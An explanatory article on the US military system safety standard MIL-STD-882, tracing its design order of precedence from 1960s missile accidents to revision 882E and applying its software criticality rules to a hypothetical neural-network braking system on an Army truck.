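# MIL-STD-882 and the system safety design order of precedence

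## From missile explosions to a military standard, 1946 to 2000

MIL-STD-882 is the United States Department of Defense's standard for system safety, the engineering and management discipline of finding hazards in a whole system and removing or reducing them, from first design to disposal. The department issued the standard in July 1969, and its current, fifth revision, 882E, dates from 2012. The standard's core is a ranking of ways to deal with a hazard, called the order of precedence. Designers remove the hazard if they can. If they can't, they reduce it by design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. The ranking had four steps until 882E increased them to five. The ranking began in the Air Force's missile programs of the early 1960s, and people now apply it to software and artificial intelligence as well as to aircraft and munitions.

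The standard uses "mishap" and "hazard" more narrowly than everyday speech does. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), revision 882A, defines a mishap as an unplanned event or series of events that kills or injures people, makes them ill through their work, or damages or destroys equipment or property. Later revisions added damage to the environment. Revision 882A defines a hazard as an existing or potential condition that can result in a mishap, and gives the example that fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, "whereas the fuel itself is not". An aircraft needs fuel, so an engineer who listed "fuel" as the hazard could remove it only by grounding the aircraft. If the hazard is instead fuel dripping onto a hot duct, a designer can eliminate it, for instance by rerouting the fuel line.

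The same text defines risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and its probability. A "system" includes people, tools, facilities and software as well as the machine, so the engineer has to account for mistakes a mechanic is likely to make.

Safety means freedom from the conditions that cause such harm. In *A Guide to DoD System Safety Processes and Organizations*, Hormuth (1977) explained to program managers that this means no system that performs any function can be absolutely safe. Someone therefore has to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. When a named authority makes that decision formally, it is called risk acceptance.

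### Fly, fix, fly

Aircraft designers had long worked by trial and error. According to the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety*, they designed an aircraft with the best knowledge available, flew it until problems appeared or it crashed, then corrected the problems and flew it again. Engineers called this "fly-fix-fly", and it worked best with low, slow aircraft.

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the fly-fix-fly method considerable credit. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), she explains that investigators reconstructed the cause of an accident, engineers acted to prevent a repeat, and the fixes eventually passed into standards and codes of practice. Commercial aviation still uses this method successfully because airliner designs change slowly and old lessons keep their value. But fly-fix-fly cannot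 prevent the first accident of a given kind. According to figures Leveson cites, the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died in them. Investigators blamed most of those accidents on pilots.

Some engineers in the industry had already objected to addressing safety only after accidents. According to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), Amos L. Wood gave the first formal presentation of system safety in January 1946, at the annual meeting of the Institute of Aeronautical Sciences in New York. Wood discussed how an aircraft manufacturer should organize its safety program, and called for continuous attention to safety in design and for analysis before accidents as well as after them. William I. Stieglitz followed in September with "Engineering for Safety", published in 1948. Stieglitz argued that safety "must be designed and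 built into airplanes", just as performance and structural integrity are. Stieglitz also wanted manufacturers to have a safety group with the same standing as the stress or aerodynamics groups, reasoning that no ordinary engineer could keep up with the whole subject.

Stieglitz also recognized that when an accident does not happen, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it. The handbook's evidence has the same problem. Through 1981, the Navy's F-4 fighter, which had no formal system safety program, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 5.77 for the F-14, whose airframe did have one. The Air Force Safety Agency did not consider this proof because the aircraft differed in technology, contractor and operating environment. The F-14 program also spent at least $110 million on 66 safety changes between 1973 and 1982, even though safety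 had been part of the design from the start.

### Missiles with no pilot to blame

Ballistic missiles exposed the weakness of fly-fix-fly much more clearly. The United States developed the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles in the 1950s, using new technology and under intense political pressure. Nobody on those projects was specifically responsible for system safety. Leveson writes in *An Introduction to System Safety*, a later article for NASA's magazine *ASK*, that each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own component or subsystem. No one was responsible for the interfaces between these parts, and many problems there went unnoticed until it was too late. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilot error,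 but it could not do so here because the missiles had no pilots.

An Air Force manual that Leveson quotes describes several missile accidents of the period. In one, the designers of a silo elevator had chosen its counterweights only for raising a fueled missile to the surface for firing. They had not considered that after an exercise the crew would have to lower the fueled missile to drain it. On the first attempt, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet. The missile then fell, widening the silo from 40 feet across to about 100. In another accident, a single failure in a hydraulic system dropped a 120-ton door and killed five people. In a third, a test went ahead against the safety engineer's advice although oxygen had built up in the silo, and the fire destroyed a missile.

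The elevator best fits Leveson's diagnosis. Its designers solved the immediate problem but made a mistake about how the elevator would interact with the rest of the missile's operation over its working life. The door was a more ordinary component failure. The oxygen fire was a management failure, because someone had seen the danger and warned of it. These differences may help explain why system safety developed as a management discipline as well as an engineering one. Making someone responsible for the interfaces would not have helped a test crew that ignored its safety engineer.

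Correcting the faults afterward was also prohibitively expensive. Investigators found so many deficiencies that the Air Force retired the Atlas F rather than pay for the modifications, and hurried the next missile, Minuteman, into service. Learning from the first accident was also unacceptable for a weapon with a nuclear warhead, regardless of cost.

### The ballistic missile exhibit of 1962

The ranking first appeared in BSD Exhibit 62-41, a specification for the development of Air Force ballistic missiles. BSD stands for the Ballistic Systems Division, the part of the Air Force that bought the missiles. The exhibit dates from 1962. The Air Force Safety Agency's handbook gives April 1960 in one passage, but a page later it gives April 1962, with another release that October. Leveson dates the Air Force's first system safety specification to 1962. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a history of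 the standard by Bob McAllister of the Air Force and Jimmy Turner of the contractor Raytheon, gives the same year. The 1960 date would also place the exhibit three months before the missile division had a system safety office.

Atlas F squadrons became operational only in the second half of 1962, so their losses cannot have prompted a specification first issued in April of that year. Those losses strengthened a case that earlier accidents had already made. In *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems*, Gordon (1964) attributed the need for the new discipline to "costly missile mishap experience" in general, which is probably the safest explanation.

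Exhibit 62-41 covered only ballistic missiles, and only the period from initial design to installation and checkout. Within those limits it was thorough. Contractors had to analyze and classify hazards systematically, write a system safety engineering plan, and submit their procedures to the Air Force for approval. For dealing with what they found, the exhibit listed four preferences:

1. design to minimize the hazard
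2. safety devices
3. warning devices
4. special procedures

The measures are ranked in this order because each step down adds something that can go wrong. Once a designer has removed a hazard, nobody has to do anything further about it. A safety device has to function at the right moment. A warning has to function, and then a person has to notice it and react correctly. A procedure depends on people remembering and following it every time, including when they are tired or behind schedule.

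In practice, the lowest-ranked control is often the first one available. The Air Force Safety Agency reports that a safety engineer on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. The engineer checked with two other programs that used the same system, the RF-4C and the A-7D. Commanders quickly barred all these aircraft from certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the equipment. The ban was a procedure, the weakest kind of control, but it was the right immediate response. The order of precedence concerns which controls a program should accept in the long term.

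In the fall of 1962, the director of the Minuteman program made system safety a contract deliverable, which the contractor owed the government along with the missile. Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal, contractual system safety program. The safety analysis had started a little earlier. Gordon lists a Boeing safety report, dated 21 March 1962, on WS-133A, the Air Force's designation for the first Minuteman.

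The exhibit also required safety to be consistent with the program's other requirements, a principle that later readers of the ranking tend to forget. Safety competed with those requirements, and design requirements could take priority over safety design. From the beginning, the order of precedence established which kind of remedy engineers should try first, but it did not guarantee that safety would take priority over weight, cost or range.

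### From missiles to every military system

In September 1963 the Air Force turned the exhibit into a general military specification, MIL-S-38130, for aeronautical, missile, space and electronic systems. According to the handbook's tabulation, this specification introduced the instructions to eliminate catastrophic hazards and minimize critical ones. The June 1966 revision, MIL-S-38130A, added the aim of "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements" and extended system safety work to the modernization of existing equipment. It also required a Gross Hazard Study, a qualitative review early in the concept phase, while the design was still easy to change.

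The other services had their own reasons to follow. Leveson notes that the Army was losing many people in helicopter accidents, and that in 1966 the Department of Defense ordered system safety programs on all development and modification contracts. In August 1967 the three services began a review that produced MIL-STD-882. Leveson dates the standard to June 1969, but the cover of the next revision gives 15 July. The standard applied to all the services and to a system's entire life. Because it also covered small programs, it allowed "tailoring", which let the office buying a system drop or adapt requirements that did not suit it.

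The original 882 graded hazards by severity but not by probability. In June 1977 the department issued 882A, which added a probability scale from "frequent" to "impossible" and reversed the severity scale so that Category I became the worst. The probability scale let programs compare a severe but very unlikely mishap with a less severe, more common one. It also introduced risk acceptance, in which an official could decide that some risks were low enough to keep. Hormuth's typical limit for a catastrophic event was a probability of one in a million, per hour for equipment that runs continuously and per use for something like a switch. For a marginal event, the limit was one in a hundred.

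This could have undermined the ranking, because a team could argue that a sufficiently improbable hazard needed no redesign. 882A partly answered this by saying that, since the priority was to eliminate hazards by design, a procedure that considered only severity "will generally suffice" during early design. Probability might become necessary for hazards that remained after that stage. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a team that can cheaply remove a lethal hazard has no need to know how often it would have killed someone. Early estimates of probability are also poor, and the Department of Defense conceded in the same text that putting a number on a hazard is generally not possible early in the process. Leveson adds that designers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety in the early phases. Most chances to eliminate hazards have therefore passed by the time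 good estimates exist.

882A set out the ranking in four short paragraphs. Engineers were first to "design to eliminate hazards" and to control through design selection any they could not eliminate. The second choice was "fixed, automatic, or other protective safety design features or devices", which had to be checked periodically. The third was devices that detected the hazardous condition and gave a warning, with signals that made a wrong reaction as unlikely as possible. Procedures and training were for cases "where it is impossible to eliminate or adequately control a hazard" by the other means.

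### Expansion, then a cut

The next two revisions mostly expanded the standard. In March 1984, the department reorganized it as 882B, with individual tasks that a program office could write into a contract. This revision also added guidance on tailoring and risk acceptance, and was the first to cover software in detail. An appendix held sample risk matrices, grids that rank each hazard by severity and probability. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), or 882C, followed in January 1993. It combined the hardware and software work and had 21 tasks in four groups, from program management to verification.

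882C also offered example numbers for the probability levels. According to McAllister and Turner, a committee chose them. "Improbable" meant less than one in a million because that figure was customary in the munitions world and seemed out of reach, and "remote" had to cover three orders of magnitude because there were too few levels. 882C did not specify whether the numbers applied to one item or to a whole fleet. A mishap with a chance of one in 100,000 for each aircraft has a chance of about one in 100 across a fleet of a thousand. The next revision applied the numbers to the individual item.

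That revision came out of acquisition reform, a policy under which the government would state the performance it wanted and leave the method to the contractor. Defense Secretary William Perry moved the department toward commercial standards under this policy in 1994. Leveson writes that Perry abolished all military standards and that the department readopted 882 some years later. According to the handbook, however, program managers generally needed a waiver to require 882C, while contractors remained free to use it. The department kept the standard on condition that its form changed, and in February 2000 the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), or 882D, replaced 882C. The tasks went to a separate reference collection, and only eight general steps, filling about two pages, remained mandatory.

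The fourth of those steps contained the ranking, under the name it still has, the "system safety design order of precedence". The order was the same as in 1962, but the wording around it had changed.

| Measure | 882A (1977) | 882C (1993) | 882D (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | "Design for minimum hazard": eliminate, or else control the hazard | "Design for minimum risk": eliminate, or else reduce risk to a level the buying office accepts | Eliminate, or else reduce mishap risk to an acceptable level |
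| Safety devices | Periodic checks required | Periodic checks required where applicable | No mention of checks |
| Warning devices | Signals must minimize wrong reactions | Same requirement | No mention of wrong reactions |
| Procedures and training | Where other means are "impossible" | Where other means are "impractical" | Where other means are "impractical" |

Most of the change in principle had happened by 1993. Between 882A and 882C, the focus of the first step changed from hazard to risk, and the condition for relying on procedures changed from the earlier steps being impossible to their being impractical, which leaves room for considering cost and schedule. But 882C also added a rule against relying on warnings alone for the worst hazards, which 882D then softened. 882D mainly removed detail about how to do each step well. It also dropped from its requirements the allowance for judging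 early designs by severity alone, and had developers assess severity and probability together for every hazard.

The definition of system safety shifted in the same direction. In 1977 the Department of Defense defined it as the "optimum degree of safety" within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. By 2000 the department had made its aim "to achieve acceptable mishap risk" within similar limits. Under the older definition, a designer is expected to keep improving safety for as long as the constraints allow. Under the newer one, a program can stop when the right official judges the risk acceptable, so more depends on who that official is and what they know.

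Practitioners complained that 882D gave them too little to put in a contract. Leveson called the readopted standard "watered-down". Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, reported that government and industry wanted the task descriptions back so that program offices could cite them again. McAllister and Turner said "We overdid it" when describing the replacement, which was still being drafted.

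## The order of precedence in the current standard, 882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or 882E, replaced 882D on 11 May 2012. It brought back the task descriptions, which practitioners had wanted back. If a contract cites the standard without naming any tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor. The order of precedence still applies in that case because it is one of the general requirements, in paragraph 4.3.4.

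The order has remained in place through a decade of review. The department amended 882E in September 2023, through Change 1, to cover harm to civilians in military operations. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) listed the amendments, none of which altered the order. Hales also reported that the working group reviewing the standard considered an order of precedence one of ten elements that any replacement must have. The group identified 31 standards from outside government, evaluated the only viable one and rejected it. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) counted 62 gaps in the current text and described a possible 882F. A U.S. Air Force safety instruction of 1 May 2026 still requires the order as paragraph 4.3.4 defines it.

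### Five steps in an eight-part process

882E divides system safety work into eight elements. A program documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses their risk, identifies possible mitigation measures, reduces the risk, verifies the reduction, obtains formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and manages hazards for the rest of the system's life. The order of precedence belongs to the fourth element, identifying mitigation measures. Engineers therefore assess a hazard's risk before they look for measures to reduce it, and they estimate how much each measure would help before choosing one. They record all of this in a hazard tracking system that both the contractor and the government can read.

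The five steps are:

1. Eliminate the hazard through design selection. The designer chooses a design or material in which the hazard does not exist, such as a cleaning solvent that cannot burn.
2. Reduce the risk through design alteration. The hazard remains, but a mishap becomes less likely or less severe. The Air Force Safety Agency describes a safety engineer on the F-18 fighter who convinced the program that letting a hot-air duct run hotter would be dangerous.
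3. Add engineered features or devices. An engineered feature actively interrupts the sequence leading to a mishap. The same F-18 engineer wanted the duct's shutoff valve to close whenever it lost power.
4. Provide warning devices. The PAVE LOW helicopter needed one for its faulty radar circuit.
5. Use signage, procedures, training and personal protective equipment, such as goggles. The temporary ban on low-level flights in the PAVE LOW case was a procedure.

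Earlier versions grouped eliminating hazards and reducing risk under "design". 882E made them separate steps, which increased the total from four to five. Under the old list, a team could claim the same rank for moving a dangerous pipe a few inches as for removing it.

A program can use several steps for one hazard. For example, it adds a warning device when engineered features do not lower the risk enough or are not feasible.

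### How engineers rate a hazard

Engineers rate the severity of the possible mishap from 1 to 4. A mishap belongs in a category if it could have any one of the results listed in that category's row.

| Severity | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible, significant | $1 million to $10 million |
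| 3, Marginal | At least one lost work day | Reversible, moderate | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4, Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

They then rate the probability of the mishap from A to F. The wording below is for a single item, such as one aircraft. 882E has a parallel scale for a whole fleet.

| Probability | Meaning over the life of one item |
|---|---|
| A, Frequent | Likely to occur often |
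| B, Probable | Will occur several times |
| C, Occasional | Likely to occur sometime |
| D, Remote | Unlikely, but possible |
| E, Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may never happen |
| F, Eliminated | Incapable of occurring, because the hazard is gone |

The two ratings together give a code such as 1C, and a matrix converts the code into a risk level.

| | 1, Catastrophic | 2, Critical | 3, Marginal | 4, Negligible |
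|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F, Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The matrix is so coarse that an improbable death and an occasional injury that makes someone miss a day's work are both rated Medium. The top severity category covers everything from one death to thousands. According to a passage in the Air Force Safety Agency's handbook, equating the two "does not make sense".

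### A leak near a hot duct

Suppose an aircraft has a hydraulic line full of flammable fluid running past a hot-air duct. If the line leaks onto the duct, the fluid could catch fire and bring the aircraft down. People could die, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the team expects such a fire sometime in the life of an aircraft, the probability is Occasional. The code is then 1C, and the risk is High.

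The table goes through the five steps. Its starting probability and all later ratings are assumptions that a real team would have to support with test results or service records.

| Step | Measure | Assumed rating afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Use electric actuators there, so that no flammable fluid comes near the duct | F, Eliminated |
| Reduce by design | Move the line farther from the duct and give it fewer joints | 1E, Medium |
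| Engineered feature | Fit a valve that cuts off the fluid when the pressure drops | 1D, Serious |
| Warning device | Fit a leak detector with a cockpit light | 1D, Serious |
| Procedures and training | Train mechanics to inspect the line before every flight | 1E, Medium, if the program believes the training's advocates |

The electric actuators could introduce electrical hazards, which the team would have to rate separately. MIL-STD-882E warns that a measure chosen to suit one discipline may create hazards in another.

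Redesign and training both bring the risk to 1E, so the matrix alone gives no reason to prefer the redesign, and the training is probably cheaper. But under the order of precedence, a program may rely on procedures and training only where design changes and engineered features are not feasible and warning devices are inadequate. Here the redesign is feasible, so it comes first.

The rating claimed for training also deserves more suspicion than the redesign's, although their codes are identical. Suppose the chance of a fire without training is 1 in 500 over the life of the aircraft, and trained mechanics miss one leak in a thousand. The chance of a fire is then 1 in 500,000. 882E generally treats "improbable" as less than one in a million, so this hazard would be 1D and Serious. To reach 1E, the mechanics would have to miss fewer than one leak in 2,000, and every leak would have to be visible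 before takeoff. Nobody could confirm that miss rate without watching mechanics look for thousands of leaks. The redesign's rating is also an estimate, but engineers can at least measure the duct's temperature and its distance from the line.

The miss rate of one in a thousand comes from a real program that the Air Force Safety Agency describes without naming. The program's analysts treated risks with a probability of 10⁻⁴² as unacceptable, although such an event would be expected far less than once in the life of the universe. They left out a human error with a probability of about one in a thousand because they could not quantify it properly, and that error nearly caused a disaster.

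The people running a program also have a reason to believe an optimistic rating, because the rating determines who accepts the risk. In the handbook's example scheme, a High risk goes to the service's senior acquisition executive, while the program manager can accept a Medium one. 882E requires a representative of the system's future users to formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but does not require this for a Medium risk. So the claim that training achieves 1E could remove both the executive and the users from the decision.

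The matrix does favor one step, elimination. Level F applies only when the hazard is no longer present, and under 882E no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can move a mishap to that level. Neither thorough inspection by the mechanics nor an automatic valve removes the fluid and the hot duct, so neither can achieve level F. For a catastrophic hazard, the lowest rating above level F is Medium, so engineers must either remove the hazard or make the mishap less severe to get below Medium. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, lists level F among the additions to 882D, whose scale stopped at "improbable".

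### How good is the evidence for the ranking?

882E lists the measures "in order of decreasing effectiveness" but gives no data to support that ranking. The main argument for it is still the one behind the 1962 list, that each step down adds a device or a person that can fail.

Cost is another reason to start with design, provided the work is done early. *Hierarchy of Controls*, a page from the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, explains that removing a hazard may be cheap and simple during design but may require major changes to an existing process. On a finished aircraft, eliminating a hazard through design can be the most expensive option in the order of precedence. The Air Force Safety Agency puts the engineering change proposals for 35 safety modifications to the F-15 fighter at about $40 million, or more than a million dollars each.

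The best evidence comes from workplace safety, where practitioners use a similar ranking called the hierarchy of controls. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions, published up to July 2015. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, especially when the controls worked without anyone at the workplace having to decide to use them. Safety training was not effective without other efforts. An earlier review, the Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010), found that training improved workers' behavior but had not been shown to reduce injuries on its own.

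The finding about the decision to use a control comes closest to the reasoning behind 882E, since it suggests that depending on people weakens a measure. But the review supports a much simpler ranking than the standard's. Dyreborg and colleagues counted elimination, substitution and machine guards all as engineering controls, so their results cannot show that the first step works better than the second or third. Much of the training they studied was meant to prevent workplace injuries in general, whereas a mechanic in the hydraulic example learns to find one particular leak. Only about a third of the studies were high quality, and the reviewers could not check for publication bias. Most of the evidence also concerns ordinary workplace injuries, which are far more common than the loss of an aircraft.

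The military evidence is weaker. Even if the F-14's safety program fully explained why it had a lower accident rate than the F-4, the figures could not show which kind of measure was responsible.

The consultancy Visual Expert objects that the shorter ranking used for consumer products, "design, guard, warn", is a useful rule of thumb and not a scientific principle. The objection is fair and also applies to 882E, since a badly designed alteration can do less good than a reliable valve. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, by the psychologists Laughery and Wogalter (2020), makes a more modest claim for the same ranking, calling it a "priority scheme" that tells designers what to consider first. Under that reading, the order needs less evidence because it only has to be right often enough to be a good default. 882E also requires engineers to estimate each measure's effect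 beforehand and verify it afterward.

Dyreborg and colleagues also found moderate to strong effects when employers combined several measures, particularly when these included engineering controls. The team with the hydraulic line would probably do best to both move it and inspect it.

### What counts as "not feasible"

A program moves down the order whenever it finds that a step is "not feasible", a phrase that none of 882E's 49 definitions covers. The Department of Defense also limits the whole process to what cost, schedule and performance allow. A manager who is late and over budget can therefore decide that moving the hydraulic line is not feasible, train the mechanics instead, and still comply with the text. "Not feasible" is about as permissive as "impractical", the word used in the two previous revisions.

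Another weakness is that the standard is unclear about how far to reduce risk. Paragraph 4.3.4 calls for reducing it to the "lowest acceptable level", while the next paragraph calls for measures that achieve "an acceptable risk level". A program manager can read this as permission to stop at the first risk rating that someone will formally accept, even if a better design is affordable.

The usual defense is that a military system has to do its job. Nobody can remove every source of heat and every flammable fluid from a fighter, and the Air Force Safety Agency warns against systems that cannot perform because of "overstated safety goals". Programs would probably ignore a ranking that took no account of cost. The handbook also acknowledges that program managers frequently overrule their safety managers. Its remedy is to make the program manager either fix the problem or formally accept the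 added risk, and to record why, so that people can understand the decision years later.

That is a good remedy, but 882E only partly provides it. The minimum entries in the hazard tracking system include the measures the program identified, those it selected and who accepted the risk, but not the reason for rejecting a measure. 882C had required contractors to document their reasons whenever they left a significant hazard incompletely resolved. Under 882E, a reviewer might see that someone proposed moving the hydraulic line and that the program chose training, and still have to ask why. Requiring an entry that explains why each higher-ranked measure was not feasible would make the order much harder to evade, with little extra work.

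### Warnings as the only protection

882C had a stricter rule for the most serious hazards. Contractors could not use a warning, caution or other written advisory as the only way to reduce a Catastrophic or Critical risk "without a specific waiver" from the managing activity, usually the government office buying the system. A separate paragraph stated that efforts to reduce such hazards "shall not rely solely on" warnings, cautions, procedures or training. If a contractor found this impossible or impractical, it had to recommend alternatives to the managing activity.

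The Department of Defense dropped the waiver in 882D in 2000 and instead told developers to "avoid using" written warnings as the only method. The Air Force's handbook still printed the waiver rule that July, five months later. 882E keeps the softer rule, saying that sole reliance "should be avoided", but extends it from written warnings to everything in the fifth step (signage, procedures, training and protective equipment). The rule does not cover the fourth step, so a program could rely on a cockpit warning light alone for a catastrophic hazard without violating it.

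Under 882C, a contractor that wanted to protect the aircraft only with written warnings had to ask the government for a waiver, whatever probability it claimed for a fire. 882E dropped the waiver, so the remaining safeguard is risk acceptance, which depends on the risk rating. A claim of 1E can keep that decision at a low level of authority. The rule is therefore weakest when someone has overestimated how much training reduces the risk.

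### Terminating the system

All five steps assume that the program will go ahead, but a flowchart in the Air Force Safety Agency's handbook includes a box labeled "Terminate System". The flowchart, which predates 882E by 12 years, also has a box for each of five measures and separates design to eliminate the hazard from design to reduce it. Each measure comes with the question "Provided?" and a yes or no answer. The other boxes are a risk assessment package for management and the conclusion of the hazard analysis. Presumably, each no leads to the next measure, and the system is terminated if none of the five can handle the hazard.

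Paragraph 4.3.4 of 882E has no such branch. The standard does require an authority to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to a known hazard, so an authority can still keep a system out of use by refusing. But by then the government may have spent years and billions of dollars on it. The Air Force retired the Atlas F, for example, only after the missile had become operational.

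## Software, autonomy and AI under the standard

Engineers can estimate how often a hydraulic line will leak because many similar lines have already flown, but they have no comparable record for new software. Software work began in earnest with 882B, and 882C merged it with the hardware analysis. This was sensible because software causes physical harm through the hardware it commands, so engineers need to study the two together.

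The merger did not make it easier to estimate how often software would fail. In 882E, the Department of Defense acknowledges that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Programmers generally write such software for one application, so there is no population of identical parts whose failures can be counted. Software also does not wear out. A fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur, so a program that has run for a year without trouble may still contain faults that its inputs have not yet triggered.

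### How much control the software has

882E has engineers grade a software function by how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has over hazardous hardware, both of which they can judge in advance. The amount of control determines which of five software control categories the function falls into. 882E does not define the term "control entity", which could mean a person or another machine.

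| Software control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware when nothing else can detect a problem and step in to prevent a mishap |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
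| 4, Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety-significant information |

Crossing the category with the severity gives a software criticality index.

| Category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
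| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The software criticality index sets the level of rigor, which is how much analysis and testing the program must do. At index 1, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 omits the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no further safety analysis or testing.

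This grid looks like the risk matrix, but it measures how much work the program has to put into the software before anyone rates its risk. An index of 1 calls for the most work. It does not mean that the design is unacceptable.

### A model that brakes a truck

Suppose a neural network trained on camera images applies an Army truck's brakes when it recognizes a person or an obstacle ahead. Neither the driver nor any other system has time to step in, so the software is category 1. People could die if the network fails to brake, or if it brakes hard for a shadow with a convoy close behind. The severity is therefore Catastrophic, and the index is 1.

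The difficulties start with the requirements. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that engineers normally verify software against an explicit specification, but a trained model's specification is implicit in its data and training objective. The truck's developers can require the model to brake for people, but nobody has written rules for what a person looks like to a camera. The model is given training images instead of those rules, and the images cannot cover every person, road and kind of weather.

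Analyzing the code is harder still. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, give the example of modified condition/decision coverage. Testers using this method show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. For hand-written braking code, they might show that distance and speed each affect the decision to brake. A neural network does much the same arithmetic on every image, and its response depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Testers could run every line of its code with a few photographs and still not know whether it recognizes a pedestrian in the rain.

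Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work for the Navy, concluded that a program probably could not complete all the level-of-rigor tasks for a machine learning function that could cause a catastrophe. Testing every possible input instead would take far too long, even for small systems.

If a program leaves any index 1 work undone, it has to record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then decides whether to fund the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for the authority responsible for accepting a High risk. If nobody knows how to do the code analysis for the truck, funding won't help, and a manager who keeps this design can only ask the authority to accept the risk.

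Recording missing evidence as High risk is a good rule, since otherwise a program could improve its rating by not looking for evidence. But the rule is crude, because a model that has passed ten million test images and one that has passed a thousand would both be rated High, and the official accepting the risk would have to examine the underlying evidence to tell them apart. Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of interested parties is not encouraging on this point, since it describes the program manager as "pressured to meet military requirement" and the soldier as someone who assumes the AI is safe.

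### Giving the model less control

The program can also change the design so that the model no longer operates the brakes but sends requests to a conventional controller, which completes each command. If radar and a laser sensor each give the controller an independent check for needless braking requests and missed obstacles, the model falls into category 3. The severity stays Catastrophic because a mishap could still kill someone, but the index moves from 1 to 2, so the program no longer has to analyze the model's code. If the program leaves any other required work undone, it records the risk as Serious.

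The truck needs safeguards against both braking needlessly and hitting a pedestrian the model misses. A controller that could only veto the model's braking requests would prevent only the needless braking.

The controller also needs a grade, and it may well be category 1 because it now has final control over the brakes. But the redesign has moved that control from software that nobody can fully analyze to ordinary code, which engineers know how to analyze.

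Under the order of precedence, limiting the model to requests is a design alteration, and the sensors that catch its mistakes are engineered features. Neither eliminates the hazard. Nagy and Sivapragasam come closer to elimination, the first step, by preferring conventional code wherever it can do the job and asking programs to justify any use of machine learning. If a function does need machine learning, they want the program to justify letting it act autonomously. They aim for category 3 for any software that controls hardware in a potentially catastrophic situation, but acknowledge this is difficult when the model is the only part of the system that examines the data.

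The redesign also depends on the safeguards failing independently. If the model misses one pedestrian in a thousand, and the other sensors together miss one in a thousand for unrelated reasons, all of them will miss about one in a million. If heavy rain makes them all fail at once, the combined rate could stay close to one in a thousand.

A person could also be the control entity. An optional table in 882E's appendix rates the risk from a software defect by the number of safeguards left to prevent a catastrophic mishap. The risk is Serious if one independent interlock "or human action" remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three do. Counting interlocks and human actions equally fits poorly with the standard's own order of precedence. An interlock is a device that blocks an unsafe action, so it ranks as an engineered feature, while a human action usually depends on warnings, procedures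 and training, which rank lower.

The order of precedence is probably the better guide. Kroll and Berzins write that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective because they come to depend on the automation, tire of alarms, lose track of which mode the machine is in, or lose their skills through lack of practice. Kroll and Berzins consider these problems manageable, but program managers who count a supervisor as equal to an interlock have no reason to address them.

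### When every part works as specified

Leveson's more basic objection, which applies to conventional software as much as to trained models, is that software accidents often happen even though every component works as specified. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because the landing legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 meters above the surface. The legs had worked and the software had met its written requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

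Analyzing the requirements might have saved the lander, but more code analysis probably would not have, because the code did what the requirements called for. 882E requires requirements analysis for software criticality indices 1 to 3, but the analysis helps only if someone thinks to ask how the legs affect the sensors. The truck could have a similar accident if the model detected a person in an advertisement on the back of a bus, the radar confirmed a solid object, and the truck braked hard in fast traffic.

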